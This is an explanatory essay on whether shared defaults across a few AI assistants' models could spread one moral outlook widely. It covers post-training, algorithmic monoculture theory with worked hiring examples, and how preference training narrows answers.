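# Shared defaults in AI models and the risk of a hidden moral monoculture

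## What AI assistants share, and why it might matter morally

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers or acts on requests made in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People ask them for help with broken spreadsheets and holiday plans, but also with questions on which thoughtful people disagree, such as whether to report a colleague or what a grown child owes a parent. A few companies' models may produce most of the answers. If those models lean the same way, a very large number of people could be taking in one moral outlook while each believes the advice is their own. That would be a hidden moral monoculture, by analogy with a farming region that plants one variety of one crop. Whether it exists, or could, depends first on how companies build assistants.

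### From base model to answer

Companies build an assistant in stages. They first train a base model, a large model that learns to predict what comes next in general text. A base model can continue almost any passage, but it has no consistent way of responding. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because both patterns occur in ordinary text.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The company trains the model on human or AI judgments and on written principles until it has a settled manner and leanings. Some of these principles are public, including Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that its content directly shapes how Claude behaves. But models match these documents only loosely. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the company's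 released models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because training can teach unintended behaviour.

Whoever runs an AI product can add their own instructions to the trained model. A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model, for example, writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that customers do not normally see. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a hypothetical product called JosephAI, a general model with a system prompt telling it to help Mormons keep their faith. In one version, JosephAI takes the Mormon worldview as correct and never challenges it. In the other, it helps believers live by their religion but acknowledges tensions in the teaching and continues to present other worldviews. The system prompt is the same in both versions, so the difference comes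 from the underlying model.

The user's own request arrives last, along with anything the product has stored about that user.

A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions an assistant follows, so the bank and its customer are both principals. Askell and colleagues distinguish principals from third parties, whose interests Claude should weigh even though it does not act for them. When principals disagree, OpenAI puts its own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. A fairly small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, binds everyone, and OpenAI relies on defaults for the rest.

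A default is what a model says or does when its principal has left a matter open. OpenAI uses the word in nearly this sense, for the assistant's "best guess" when neither user nor developer has stated a preference, and its *Model Spec* (2025) lists choosing sensible defaults as a general principle. A hint is enough to change the default tone or style, but only an explicit instruction should change the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. Some of the uniformity that defaults produce is deliberate and useful. OpenAI wants people to be able to predict what the assistant will do without writing full instructions each time, and it considers less variation across similar requests a benefit of specific guidance.

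The sense of "default" that matters for a moral monoculture is slightly wider than OpenAI's, because models also have defaults that nobody chose. Perhaps no one at any company has decided whether advice about an inheritance should mention the sibling who nursed the parent, but a model giving that advice will still either mention the sibling or not.

Many moral defaults are matters of framing, meaning which considerations, options and words an answer presents, whatever it concludes. For example, when a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI approves an answer that goes straight to regulation, competition and a structured plan, and marks as a violation one that opens with ethical questions for the user to consider. There is a good defence of that rule, since the user did not ask for moral guidance. But leaving out the ethics is also a way of framing the answer, and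 the model has to produce one version or the other.

### One question from three families

In an invented example, Ruth, Owen and Helen each have an 84-year-old mother who lives alone, has fallen twice this winter and sometimes leaves the gas on. Each asks an AI assistant whether to move her into a care home. Ruth writes that children owe their parents the care they once received, and that she would be ashamed to pay strangers for it. Owen believes his mother is an adult who may take her own risks, and she has told him she wants to stay at home. Helen wants whatever is best for the whole family, including her two young sons.

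A good assistant works with these convictions. It helps Ruth plan how her mother could live with her. It helps Owen prepare for a frank talk with his mother about the risks she is accepting. It shows Helen how each arrangement would burden and benefit each member of the family. The recommendations differ, and all three users may feel well understood.

They have left much open, however. None of them has said how to weigh a broken hip against losing a garden and neighbours of forty years, or whether a carer's exhaustion is a reason to stop or a hardship that duty requires the carer to bear. Ruth mentions a brother once, without saying whether he owes as much as she does. Owen has not said what follows if his mother's memory gets so poor that her choices are no longer quite hers. Helen has not said how to weigh her mother's last years against her sons' childhood. The mother, whose life it is,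 appears in all three conversations only as a third party, so how much her side is considered depends on what the user reports and what the model does with it.

Suppose the model fills these gaps the same way each time, so that every answer puts physical safety first, tells users to look after themselves and not feel guilty, and suggests a professional assessment. A different model might have started with what the mother would lose by moving, or suggested turning to the brother or the parish before any professional. Both approaches are reasonable. The first may well be wiser, but it still takes one or more moral positions that Ruth, Owen and Helen didn't ask for.

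Filling gaps this way is not a malfunction. It is much of what makes an assistant helpful, and a model that asked about every unstated premise would be tedious to use. Askell and colleagues want Claude to look for a principal's "background desiderata", the implicit standards that users might not mention even if asked to spell out their goals, and to settle on the most plausible reading of what they want. Their example is a programmer who doesn't want the code returned in a different language. If the model guesses wrong there, the programmer finds out within minutes, but Helen has no similar way to check whether safety belonged at the top of the list.

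Ruth, Owen and Helen at least start from firm convictions. MacAskill and Davidson consider someone who asks an AI whom to vote for but has only weak views about the candidates and about how to think the question through. This person has no worked-out process of reflection for the AI to follow and would be happy with many kinds of response. The assistant could compare manifestos issue by issue, ask what the user cares about most, go through the candidates' records in office, or decline to recommend anyone and explain how to decide. A voter who starts from the economy and a voter who starts from a candidate's honesty can choose different candidates, and here the assistant picks the starting point. Its default therefore supplies most of the method, whereas in the care-home case the default fills in details around a conviction the user already holds.

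Any one such nudge is probably small, but MacAskill and Davidson argue that modest effects add up across hundreds of millions of interactions. That figure is plausible given how many people use these products. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced on 28 October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). These totals can't be added together to get a number of people, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both products.

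They also don't measure how many of those people ask moral questions. Wiblin, introducing an interview with MacAskill, asserts that hundreds of millions of people turn to AI about therapy, political opinions and how to treat others, but this isn't a measured figure. Even if only one ChatGPT user in a thousand asked a question like Helen's in a given week, that would make 1.2 million such conversations.

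### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about all this has five premises:

1. Most assistants rest on a few models.
2. Those models lean the same way on contested moral questions.
3. Users leave much open, and absorb some of what fills the gap.
4. Differences among users do not cancel the common part.
5. A common part makes shared moral errors harder to find.

If all five hold, people will keep some of their moral mistakes for longer than they would if they took advice from more independent sources.

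The first premise is the easiest to support. Rijo cites figures from the measurement company Comscore showing that two assistants handled four fifths of American users' prompts across seven assistants in June 2026, with ChatGPT at 50% and Gemini at 30%. Comscore disclosed neither its panel sizes nor its margins of error, and the shares had shifted since January, when they were 70% and 17%. Counting assistants by brand also understates the concentration, because many products run on another company's model. OpenAI has said that its models reach more than two million businesses, according to CTV News. MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge that companies building products on the same underlying models could give them a wider range of characters, but add that the models' developers would ultimately decide how wide. Researchers who study hiring and lending use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for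 the general condition in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms that share major components.

A small number of models could still have different outlooks, so the second premise needs its own support. MacAskill and Davidson see meaningful differences today between Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. They also expect that a handful of leading companies may come to resemble each other by copying what seems to work. These views are compatible, because two assistants may differ a good deal in warmth, or in what they refuse, and still both put safety at the top of Helen's list. The second premise also depends less on the first than it seems to, since a thousand separate developers who all trained their models alike would satisfy the second without the first.

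The third premise is that people leave much open in their requests to AI assistants and that they absorb what the assistants fill in. The first claim is hard to deny for anyone who has read a few requests, but the second is more doubtful and does not follow from the first. Owen may skim the paragraph about guilt and soon forget it.

MacAskill and Davidson raise a broader objection to their own view that the character of AI systems matters. They suggest that competition will push companies towards whatever users want, perhaps including customisable characters, and that users who know what they want will instruct the assistant accordingly or work around it. This objection is strong where people have firm preferences but much weaker where they have none, which is where shared defaults have their effect. People are unlikely to switch assistants over the order in which one lists considerations,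 for example. MacAskill and Davidson make the same point about an assistant that encourages people to reflect on their values, which some users might find mildly annoying, but not enough to switch.

OpenAI does not want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Instead, it wants models to follow instructions within the hard rules. This approach has a similar limit, because instructions don't settle every choice a model makes. OpenAI accepts that models often operate where people don't agree on a single morally correct answer, and that intelligence alone does not settle which tradeoffs to make. When instructions don't settle them either, the tradeoffs depend on somebody's judgment or on an accident of training.

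Premise four is that the variety among a billion users does not by itself cancel out a slant in the model. If every kitchen scale in a town reads twenty grams heavy, weighing many different things does not correct the error, because the error is in the scales. The premise could still fail. The model might fill Ruth's gaps differently from Helen's after reading what each believes, in which case their answers would have little slant in common. Or the users might react in opposite directions, with Ruth resenting the advice to look after herself and Helen accepting it.

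Under the fifth premise, sameness does harm when the shared view is a moral error, meaning a view that is false or, for those who doubt that there is moral truth, one its holders would give up after full and informed reflection. Agreement on a correct view does no such harm, and few people would call for variety if every assistant discouraged cruelty to children. But nobody knows which present views are errors. If the models overrate physical safety in old age, many families would move a parent out of her home a year or two early, for reasons that each of them finds sensible. Fewer families would then have chosen otherwise, so there would be less experience that might make the rest reconsider. Anthropic takes the general possibility of such errors seriously. Askell and colleagues write that a version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, and that people need to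 be able to identify and correct these before they spread.

### Why it would be hidden, and what it is not

Readers of a newspaper know roughly what its other readers have seen, but an assistant's users each get private answers fitted to their own requests. Ruth wrote about duty and received a plan for having her mother at home, and nothing in it looks mass-produced to her. To notice that the paragraph about guilt is a default, she would have to compare her answer with Owen's and Helen's, and she has never heard of them. Memory and custom instructions make each answer look even more personal. The shared material is also the least noticeable part of any answer, because it concerns points on which the user had stated no view to compare it with.

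A moral monoculture can be hidden even though OpenAI and Anthropic publish their principles, because readers can't tell from a rule about objectivity which consideration an assistant will list first when a million people ask about their mothers. It wouldn't be secret, since anyone can put the same question to several assistants and compare the answers.

A monoculture of this kind is easy to confuse with better-known complaints about AI, such as refusals and deliberate persuasion. Refusals are the most visible, because a user who is refused knows it and can go elsewhere. Ruth, Owen and Helen all got helpful answers. Deliberate persuasion requires someone who wants people to believe a particular thing. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, but it could keep that promise while its models gave a billion people the same unintended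 slant.

A shared default moves different groups in the same direction on questions where they had not formed an opinion, whereas an echo chamber reinforces people's existing opinions, so groups that started apart stay apart or drift further. Both can happen in a single answer. An assistant might flatter Ruth's sense of duty in the first paragraph and introduce the common view of guilt in the fourth without drawing attention to it.

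Concentrated political power is a separate and more serious problem. MacAskill and Davidson worry about it at length, with cases such as a general who tells an AI to build a regiment loyal only to him. In such cases, someone gains the means to command others. A moral monoculture could arise even if power were spread widely among well-meaning companies and users who are free to ask for something else, and it might benefit nobody.

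## Algorithmic monoculture: the idea, its main theorem and its critics

Most of the theory behind the worry about a moral monoculture comes from research on hiring and lending, where computer scientists and philosophers have studied when it is harmful for many decision-makers to use the same algorithm. The best-known result is a 2021 theorem about two firms that each have good reason to buy a tool, even though both would be better off without it. Critics have since argued that the harm is small or avoidable, but some of their best arguments depend on facts about job markets that have no counterpart in morality.

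### Crops, computers and credit

In a farming monoculture, every field fails at once if a disease arrives that the region's only crop variety can't resist. Researchers in computer security applied the comparison to networks where every machine runs the same software, because an attacker who finds one flaw can use it on all of them. Others applied it to finance. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, quote the legal scholars Danielle Keats Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wrote that lenders' methods of assessing credit had converged and then failed together when the economy changed.

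Some security specialists doubt the comparison. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argue that the usual view of software monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads". They consider a single system a sensible defence if it comes with automated diversity, which varies the copies so that an attack that works on one may fail on the next. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010) adds that one operating system locked down by experts is safer than two set up by less expert staff. It also notes that two systems provide hardly any variety compared with South America's hundreds of varieties of potato. By that standard, a world with three leading AI assistants instead of one would still be close to a monoculture.

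In all these examples, the harm comes from a shock, such as a new disease or a recession. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even in normal conditions, when everyone seems to gain from using the best one.

### Two firms and a better algorithm

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither can observe it. A firm can rank the candidates by its own private judgment or buy a ranking from a vendor whose algorithm is more accurate. The firms' private judgments are equally accurate, and their errors are independent. The vendor sends every customer the same ranking, with the same errors.

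Once both firms have chosen, they hire in random order. The first firm takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its own list. Total welfare is the combined true value of the two hires.

The firm that hires first wants the most accurate list, but the firm that hires second also has to consider what the first firm uses. If both buy the vendor's list, the second firm always gets the candidate ranked second, whereas its own list might turn up someone better whom the algorithm underrated.

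The theorem needs two conditions, one of which Kleinberg and Raghavan call a preference for the first position. It holds if, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on either list is worth more on average than the second name on that list. They illustrate it with a committee that has two posts to fill. The committee hires its top candidate today, and can either hire the runner-up or meet again tomorrow, rank everyone afresh and hire the best person left. If tomorrow's list has the same name at the top, the committee loses nothing by waiting, because tomorrow's runner-up is as good on average as today's. If tomorrow's list has a different name at the top, the committee gets a first choice instead of a runner-up, which is better on average when the condition holds, so it should meet again.

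The other condition is a preference for weaker competition, meaning that a firm that hires second does better, on average, when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because the first firm's mistakes leave better candidates available.

The theorem applies when both conditions hold. For any level of private accuracy, there is then a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by adopting, whatever the other firm does. But if both firms adopt it, their two hires are worth less in total than if both had used their private judgment.

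The proof starts with a firm whose rival uses an algorithm exactly as accurate as private judgment. The firm prefers its own ranking, because an independent ranking is better than second pick from the rival's list. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually prefers to use it too, so at some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent. At that point, two firms that share the algorithm each get what a firm would get from private judgment against a rival with the algorithm. That is less than each would get if both used private judgment, because the algorithm makes the rival a stronger competitor. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate still, each firm strictly prefers it, but their combined payoff remains lower than if neither used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver in a network.

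### A case with three candidates

Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. The rankings follow the standard Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a noise figure between 0 and 1. Lower noise therefore means higher accuracy. (Kleinberg and Raghavan use the inverse of this figure.) Let the noise be 0.5 for private judgment and 0.46 for the shared algorithm.

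With noise of 0.5, the six possible rankings have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probability of that ranking. The best candidate is ranked top with probability 4/7, the middle one with probability 2/7 and the worst with probability 1/7. A firm that hires first by private judgment therefore gets an average value of 17/7, or about 2.429.

The second firm's expected result depends on whom the first firm hired. If the first firm hired the best candidate, the second firm's own ranking places the middle candidate above the worst two times in three, giving an average value of 1.667. The average is 2.524 if the middle candidate was hired first, and 2.667 if the worst was. Weighting these averages by the probabilities of the three cases, 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, gives 2.054. Two private rankings therefore yield a total of 4.483 for the two firms.

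If both firms share the algorithm, the first hire is worth 2.472. The second firm gets the second of the three candidates on the list, who in this case is worth exactly 2 on average, however accurate the list is. The total is 4.472. The algorithm has raised the value of the first hire by 0.043 and lowered the value of the second by 0.054.

The table gives a firm's average result in each situation. Since a firm is equally likely to hire first or second, its expected payoff is half the sum in the last column.

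| Firm uses | Rival uses | If it hires first | If it hires second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private judgment | Private judgment | 2.429 | 2.054 | 4.483 |
| Shared algorithm | Private judgment | 2.472 | 2.082 | 4.553 |
| Private judgment | Shared algorithm | 2.429 | 2.029 | 4.458 |
| Shared algorithm | Shared algorithm | 2.472 | 2.000 | 4.472 |

(The second row's sum differs in the last digit because of rounding.)

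If its rival uses private judgment, a firm raises its sum from 4.483 to 4.553 by adopting the algorithm. If its rival has adopted the algorithm, the firm gets 4.472 by adopting it too and 4.458 by not adopting it. Both firms therefore adopt, and each ends up with 4.472, although each would have had 4.483 if neither had adopted.

The loss is small, about a quarter of one per cent, and arises only under narrow conditions. With private noise at 0.5, the trap exists only if the shared algorithm's noise lies between roughly 0.450 and 0.468. If the algorithm is noisier than that, a firm whose rival has adopted it would rather keep its own judgment, and if it is less noisy, it is accurate enough that sharing it is best for everyone.

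Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples mostly show small losses. In one with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, with normally distributed errors, the loss is around 4%. They can also construct cases in which the total falls from positive to negative, if a bad hire can cost a firm more than the person produces.

The two conditions do not always hold, either. The Mallows model meets them for any candidate values, and so do two common kinds of random error when there are three candidates. With fifteen candidates, though, it can be better under one of those kinds of error to copy a rival's list than to use an equally accurate independent one. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing makes no difference. The theorem therefore shows that a better algorithm can make collective decisions worse under ordinary assumptions,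 but not how often this happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that such a loss might be hard to notice, since it can persist at a low level without causing a crash.

### People whom every employer rejects

The theorem measures harm by the quality of the people hired. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman are more concerned about the people turned away. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, summarise the objection that Creel has developed with several co-authors. An applicant rejected by one firm's algorithm still has a chance at a firm that uses a different one, but if all firms use the same algorithm, it can shut that person out of a whole line of work. Creel and Hellman propose banning any one company's algorithm from dominating a sector of hiring or lending. In later work, Creel argues that the people shut out could reasonably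 reject such a system if a cheap alternative would reduce exclusion, and suggests that firms add some randomness to their screening.

To test whether shared technology really has this effect, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, needed a measure. They widened the idea of monoculture from identical algorithms to algorithms that share components, such as training data. They then defined outcome homogenization as a ratio:

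*Share of people whom every system fails ÷ the systems' individual failure rates multiplied together*

For example, if three employers each reject half their applicants independently, one applicant in eight will be rejected by all three. If one in four actually is, the ratio is 2. Chance alone would produce a ratio of 1. Inaccurate systems will sometimes all fail the same person by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues divided by the expected rate to isolate any further tendency to fail the same people.

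They trained sets of models to predict things like credit risk, employment and health insurance. The models in each set learned either from the same records or from separate records drawn from the same source. Sharing records generally raised the ratio, though not in every run. Error rates were nearly identical either way, so someone who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference. The effect was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a standard fairness audit could miss it too.

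Sharing a large general model had mixed results. On a task with photographs, classifiers built on a shared model failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had predicted. On text, outcomes were most alike when the researchers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. These were small classifiers, very different from today's assistants, but the results are a reason not to assume that a shared base model leads to shared verdicts, since how developers adapt it can make outcomes more or less alike.

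Four years later, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) provided evidence from real hiring in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They obtained records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and planning, and a model for each position either recommends them or doesn't. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If rejections were independent and all occurred at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would be about 3%, though this is only a rough guide because positions differ. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which is also more than chance would predict.

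For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, applicants were rejected by every firm as often as they would be if the firms decided independently. The researchers suggest that the excess of such rejections at pymetrics may be distinctive to sharing one vendor.

The contrast is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, apart from traits such as race and age that they wanted to test. Real applicants differ in ability, so competent employers would tend to reject the same weak ones even if they decided independently. Pymetrics also stores each person's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so one poor performance can count against an applicant many times. This harms applicants, but part of the harm comes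 from shared information about them and would remain if every employer wrote its own algorithm.

When the vendor pymetrics ran a sample of applicants through 495 of its models, at least 52 recommended even the least successful applicant. But to be almost sure of at least one recommendation, an applicant would need to apply for 25 positions, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

### A market with many firms

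Kleinberg and Raghavan's main result concerns two firms whose candidates accept any offer they get. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), Peng and Garg model many firms, and applicants who have preferences about where to work. There are fewer jobs than applicants. Firms estimate each applicant's true value with random error. They all share one estimate in a monoculture, while in a polyculture each firm makes its own, with independent errors. Each firm makes offers to everyone above a cutoff score, set so that it just fills its places, and applicants take the offer they like best.

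In a polyculture, an applicant gets a job if the highest of her scores clears the cutoff. With 25 firms she has 25 chances of a lucky score, but so does everyone else, so the cutoff rises. If very large errors are rare enough, as they are under the normal distribution, then with many firms everyone's best score exceeds their true value by about the same amount, and luck has little effect on who is hired. As the number of firms grows, the market gets closer to hiring only the best applicants, even though the firms share no information. In a monoculture each applicant has one score, and adding firms does not correct its errors. With enough firms, a polyculture therefore hires better applicants even if each firm's own judgment is much less accurate than the shared algorithm.

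This advantage is far larger than the quarter of one per cent in the three-candidate case, but it depends on how the errors are distributed. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work by Peng and Garg showing that the result reverses when very large errors are common. The highest score then reflects luck alone, and in the limit a polyculture hires at random.

In Peng and Garg's monoculture, every applicant who gets a job gets her first choice, because a score high enough for one firm is high enough for all of them. Applicants in a polyculture often have to settle for a firm lower on their list. Sending more applications helps in a polyculture but not in a monoculture, which is a point in monoculture's favour if richer applicants can afford to apply more widely. The same number of people end up without a job in both, because the number of jobs is the same, but they may be different people. A strong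 applicant with one unlucky score may go without a job in a monoculture, whereas she would almost certainly get one in a polyculture.

### The case for the defence

Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 theorem, has since become one of monoculture's more careful defenders. He and Hedden answer the exclusion objection with Peng and Garg's point about the number of jobs. They argue that rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all, even if every firm ranks applicants in the same order, because once the first firm has hired its top choice, the runner-up is at the top of the list for the next. Polyculture would employ more people only if firms hired everyone above some fixed score, which amounts to assuming that there are more jobs in the economy.

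They also argue that, for someone who knows nothing about how the algorithms work, the risk to any group is the same under a monoculture as under a polyculture. Suppose 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates. A shared algorithm that ranks every member of some group in the bottom ten will leave the whole group jobless, and it seems unlikely that 90 separate algorithms would all do the same. But separate algorithms can leave someone jobless without all ranking that person near the bottom. If each algorithm ranks a different candidate first, a person whom all 90 rank second is not hired.

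This reply deals well with the claim that monoculture excludes *more* people, but less well with the case of a person who is repeatedly rejected because of the same mistake. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent work, and that an accurate polyculture might also reject the same people repeatedly. Both points are fair, though the first assumes that the algorithm's mistake concerns something the applicant can change.

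Critics accept the argument from information, that many independent algorithms do better than one of similar quality, but doubt that the algorithms are really independent. Hiring managers tended to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents long before they used hiring software, and they still do. Separate algorithms often learn from overlapping data and assess the same CVs, so their mistakes can coincide too, which reduces the benefit of using many algorithms instead of one.

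Peng and Garg compare a world where all firms must share a ranking with one where none do, but real firms can choose. A firm that sees that a shared algorithm is missing good candidates can profit by looking for information of its own. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg (not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 theorem), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) study the best total welfare that firms could achieve together, divided by the worst total they can end up with when each firm does what is best for itself. They proved that this ratio, called the price of anarchy, is at most 2 for any number of firms and any mixture of private and shared rankings, so firms choosing for themselves still achieve at least half of the best possible total.

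The argument compares the people hired in the best arrangement with those hired when firms act selfishly. Suppose that at least half the value of the best arrangement comes from people whom an earlier firm has already hired in the selfish one. Those people have jobs in both, so the selfish total is at least half the best. Otherwise, more than half the value comes from people who are still available when their firm's turn comes. Each firm could then switch to the ranking it would have used in the best arrangement and, on average, do at least as well as if it hired its person from that group. If no firm wants to switch, the firms together must already be getting more than half the best total.

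The ratio can come arbitrarily close to 2. For example, a huge pool might contain one candidate worth 1, another worth slightly less, and others who are all worth nothing. One shared algorithm always ranks the best candidate first and orders the others at random. A second always ranks both valuable candidates near the top, in no particular order. If all the firms used the second algorithm, they would hire both. But each firm prefers the first algorithm because it guarantees the best candidate to whichever firm hires first, so the other valuable candidate almost certainly goes unhired.

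Kleinberg and colleagues find the bound reassuring, and it does rule out disastrous losses, but a limit of 2 still allows the loss of half the possible value. The bound also assumes that, for any two candidates and any order of the others, a ranking is at least as likely to put the two in the right order as in the wrong one. The bound weakens if rankings violate this assumption to a limited degree, and the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms if the violation has no limit.

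Hedden and Raghavan's last reply is that a monoculture can use all the information available in a polyculture. Someone could collect the separate algorithms' scores, average them and give every firm the result. In their simulation with 1,000 candidates, this pooled algorithm produced the best hires, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did noticeably worse. The pooled algorithm did best because it used all the available information in every decision, whereas each firm in the polyculture used only its own.

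They admit that pooling may not be practical. Someone would first have to build all the separate algorithms, or ask every hiring manager for an opinion, and that may defeat the purpose of having one algorithm. They conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, although they take more seriously the worry that it leaves too many options untried.

### From job candidates to moral views

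The 2021 theorem depends on scarcity. A firm can lose by using the same ranking as a rival because, once the rival has hired the best candidate, the firm has to take the next name on the list. Moral views aren't scarce in this way. If one person decides that her mother's safety comes first, another can still decide the same about hers. If the shared view is also the more accurate one, both gain by adopting it and the paradox doesn't arise. The theorem alone therefore can't show that a moral monoculture does harm.

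The best reply to the exclusion objection also depends on scarcity, so it doesn't carry over to AI advice either. Firms with places to fill must work down even a shared list of candidates, so the runner-up still gets a job. Families don't have to work down a list of moral considerations. If every assistant puts physical safety first and the loss of a garden and old neighbours fifth, that loss may get little thought in any family. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that some cases are like this, such as film awards, where every jury can honour the same actor and a shared ranking would leave more actors with nothing. They expect competition to limit the effect, because viewers would lose interest in a ceremony whose winners they already knew. Users of AI assistants won't get bored in the same way, because they don't see one another's answers.

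All these models also assume a true ranking against which to count mistakes. Even if one exists for Helen's question, she can't look it up, and nobody can measure the noise in moral advice and find that an assistant's is 0.46 and a sister's is 0.5. The difficulty of checking moral advice also weakens the argument from free choice. An employer usually finds out about a bad hire and then has a reason to look for better information, but a family that moved a parent out of her home too early may never learn of the mistake.

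Pooling has a related problem. Hedden and Raghavan's simulation averages many estimates of one number, but Ruth's sense of duty and Owen's respect for his mother's choices aren't estimates of that kind. A compromise between them might be a view that neither Ruth nor Owen could accept.

The argument from information holds up better. Advisers who make different mistakes can together notice things that any one of them would miss, whether the question is about duties to parents or about job applicants. But the doubt about independence still applies. Without an assistant, Ruth might have asked her sister, her doctor and her priest, who may have shared many assumptions, so a shared default takes away something less than full independence.

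The bound on lost welfare is the least reassuring. Even if moral views were scarce, the limit of 2 would apply only to advice that ranks the better of any two options first at least half the time. That is a reasonable assumption for random mistakes, but a moral error shared by developers and their training data could put the worse option first nearly every time.

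## Why models from different companies come to share moral defaults

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each train their own models, so if those models make the same moral assumptions, the assumptions must have a common cause. It could be the text the models learn from, the way post-training narrows their answers, or the raters and written principles that guide post-training. Models also learn from one another's output, and companies imitate each other. There is good evidence that post-training narrows answers, fair evidence that the training text is slanted, and much thinner evidence for the other explanations.

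### The text they learn from

A base model learns to predict text, so opinions common in its training text become likely in its output. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that this pulls models towards the norms of well-off English speakers in rich countries, because the text overrepresents them. They add that prediction itself favours common ideas over rare ones. But if one writer in fifty takes a certain view of duty to parents, a good base model will express it about one time in fifty, as long as the developer lets it choose continuations in proportion to their probability. The view disappears only if the developer restricts the model to its most likely choices or later training removes it.

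Much of the evidence for a moral slant comes from models that companies have since replaced. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a survey of research on how much models' answers vary, cites studies from 2022 to 2024 in which models without special instructions tended to match the moral and cultural norms of the United States, other English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. Dhingra attributes the slant partly to skewed training text and unequal participation in the internet.

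Asking a model the same question in different languages gives a better clue that its training text matters. Other studies in Dhingra's survey, also from 2023 and 2024, found that the answers could differ culturally between languages. The model was the same each time, so the most likely explanation is that it had learned from different writers in each language.

A model trained on slanted text can still say a wide range of things, and something has to make one of them the default. The mathematics of post-training and a recent experiment on eight families of models both suggest that post-training matters a great deal. However, Sourati and colleagues cite a 2023 study suggesting that it changes surface style more than meaning, in which case the training text would explain most of the sameness.

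### How a 60% preference becomes a 98% default

Suppose a company has two draft answers to Helen's question about her mother. Answer A starts with the risk of another fall, and answer B with what her mother would lose by moving. The company shows both to its raters, and 60% prefer A.

In a standard method, the company uses such choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The reward model learns scores whose difference predicts how the raters split:

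*Share who prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))*

A split of 60 to 40 means odds of 1.5 to 1, so A scores higher than B by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

The company then trains the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started with. Without the penalty, the assistant might learn to write strange text that happens to score well. The number β (beta) sets the weight of the penalty. The best compromise between score and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to:

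*Starting probability × exp(score ÷ β)*

At that compromise, the company gains nothing by moving a little more probability from B to A. Per unit of probability, the move raises the score by 0.41 and the penalty by β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has already raised the odds of A. These two amounts are equal when that factor is 1.5 to the power 1/β.

If the starting model gave A and B equally often, then with β = 1 the odds of A over B are 1.5 to 1, and the assistant gives A 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The assistant then gives A about 98% of the time, so Helen rarely sees B, even though 40% of raters preferred it.

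The table shows how often the assistant gives A after training from an even start.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 48% | 46% | 31% |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

These numbers depend on the choice of β, which is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The value 0.1 therefore illustrates strong training and isn't a measurement of any company's. The numbers also assume an even start. If the starting model gave A only one time in twenty, the same training would raise A's share to about 75%. Finally, the formula describes training that reaches its best possible result, so stopping early would narrow the model's answers less.

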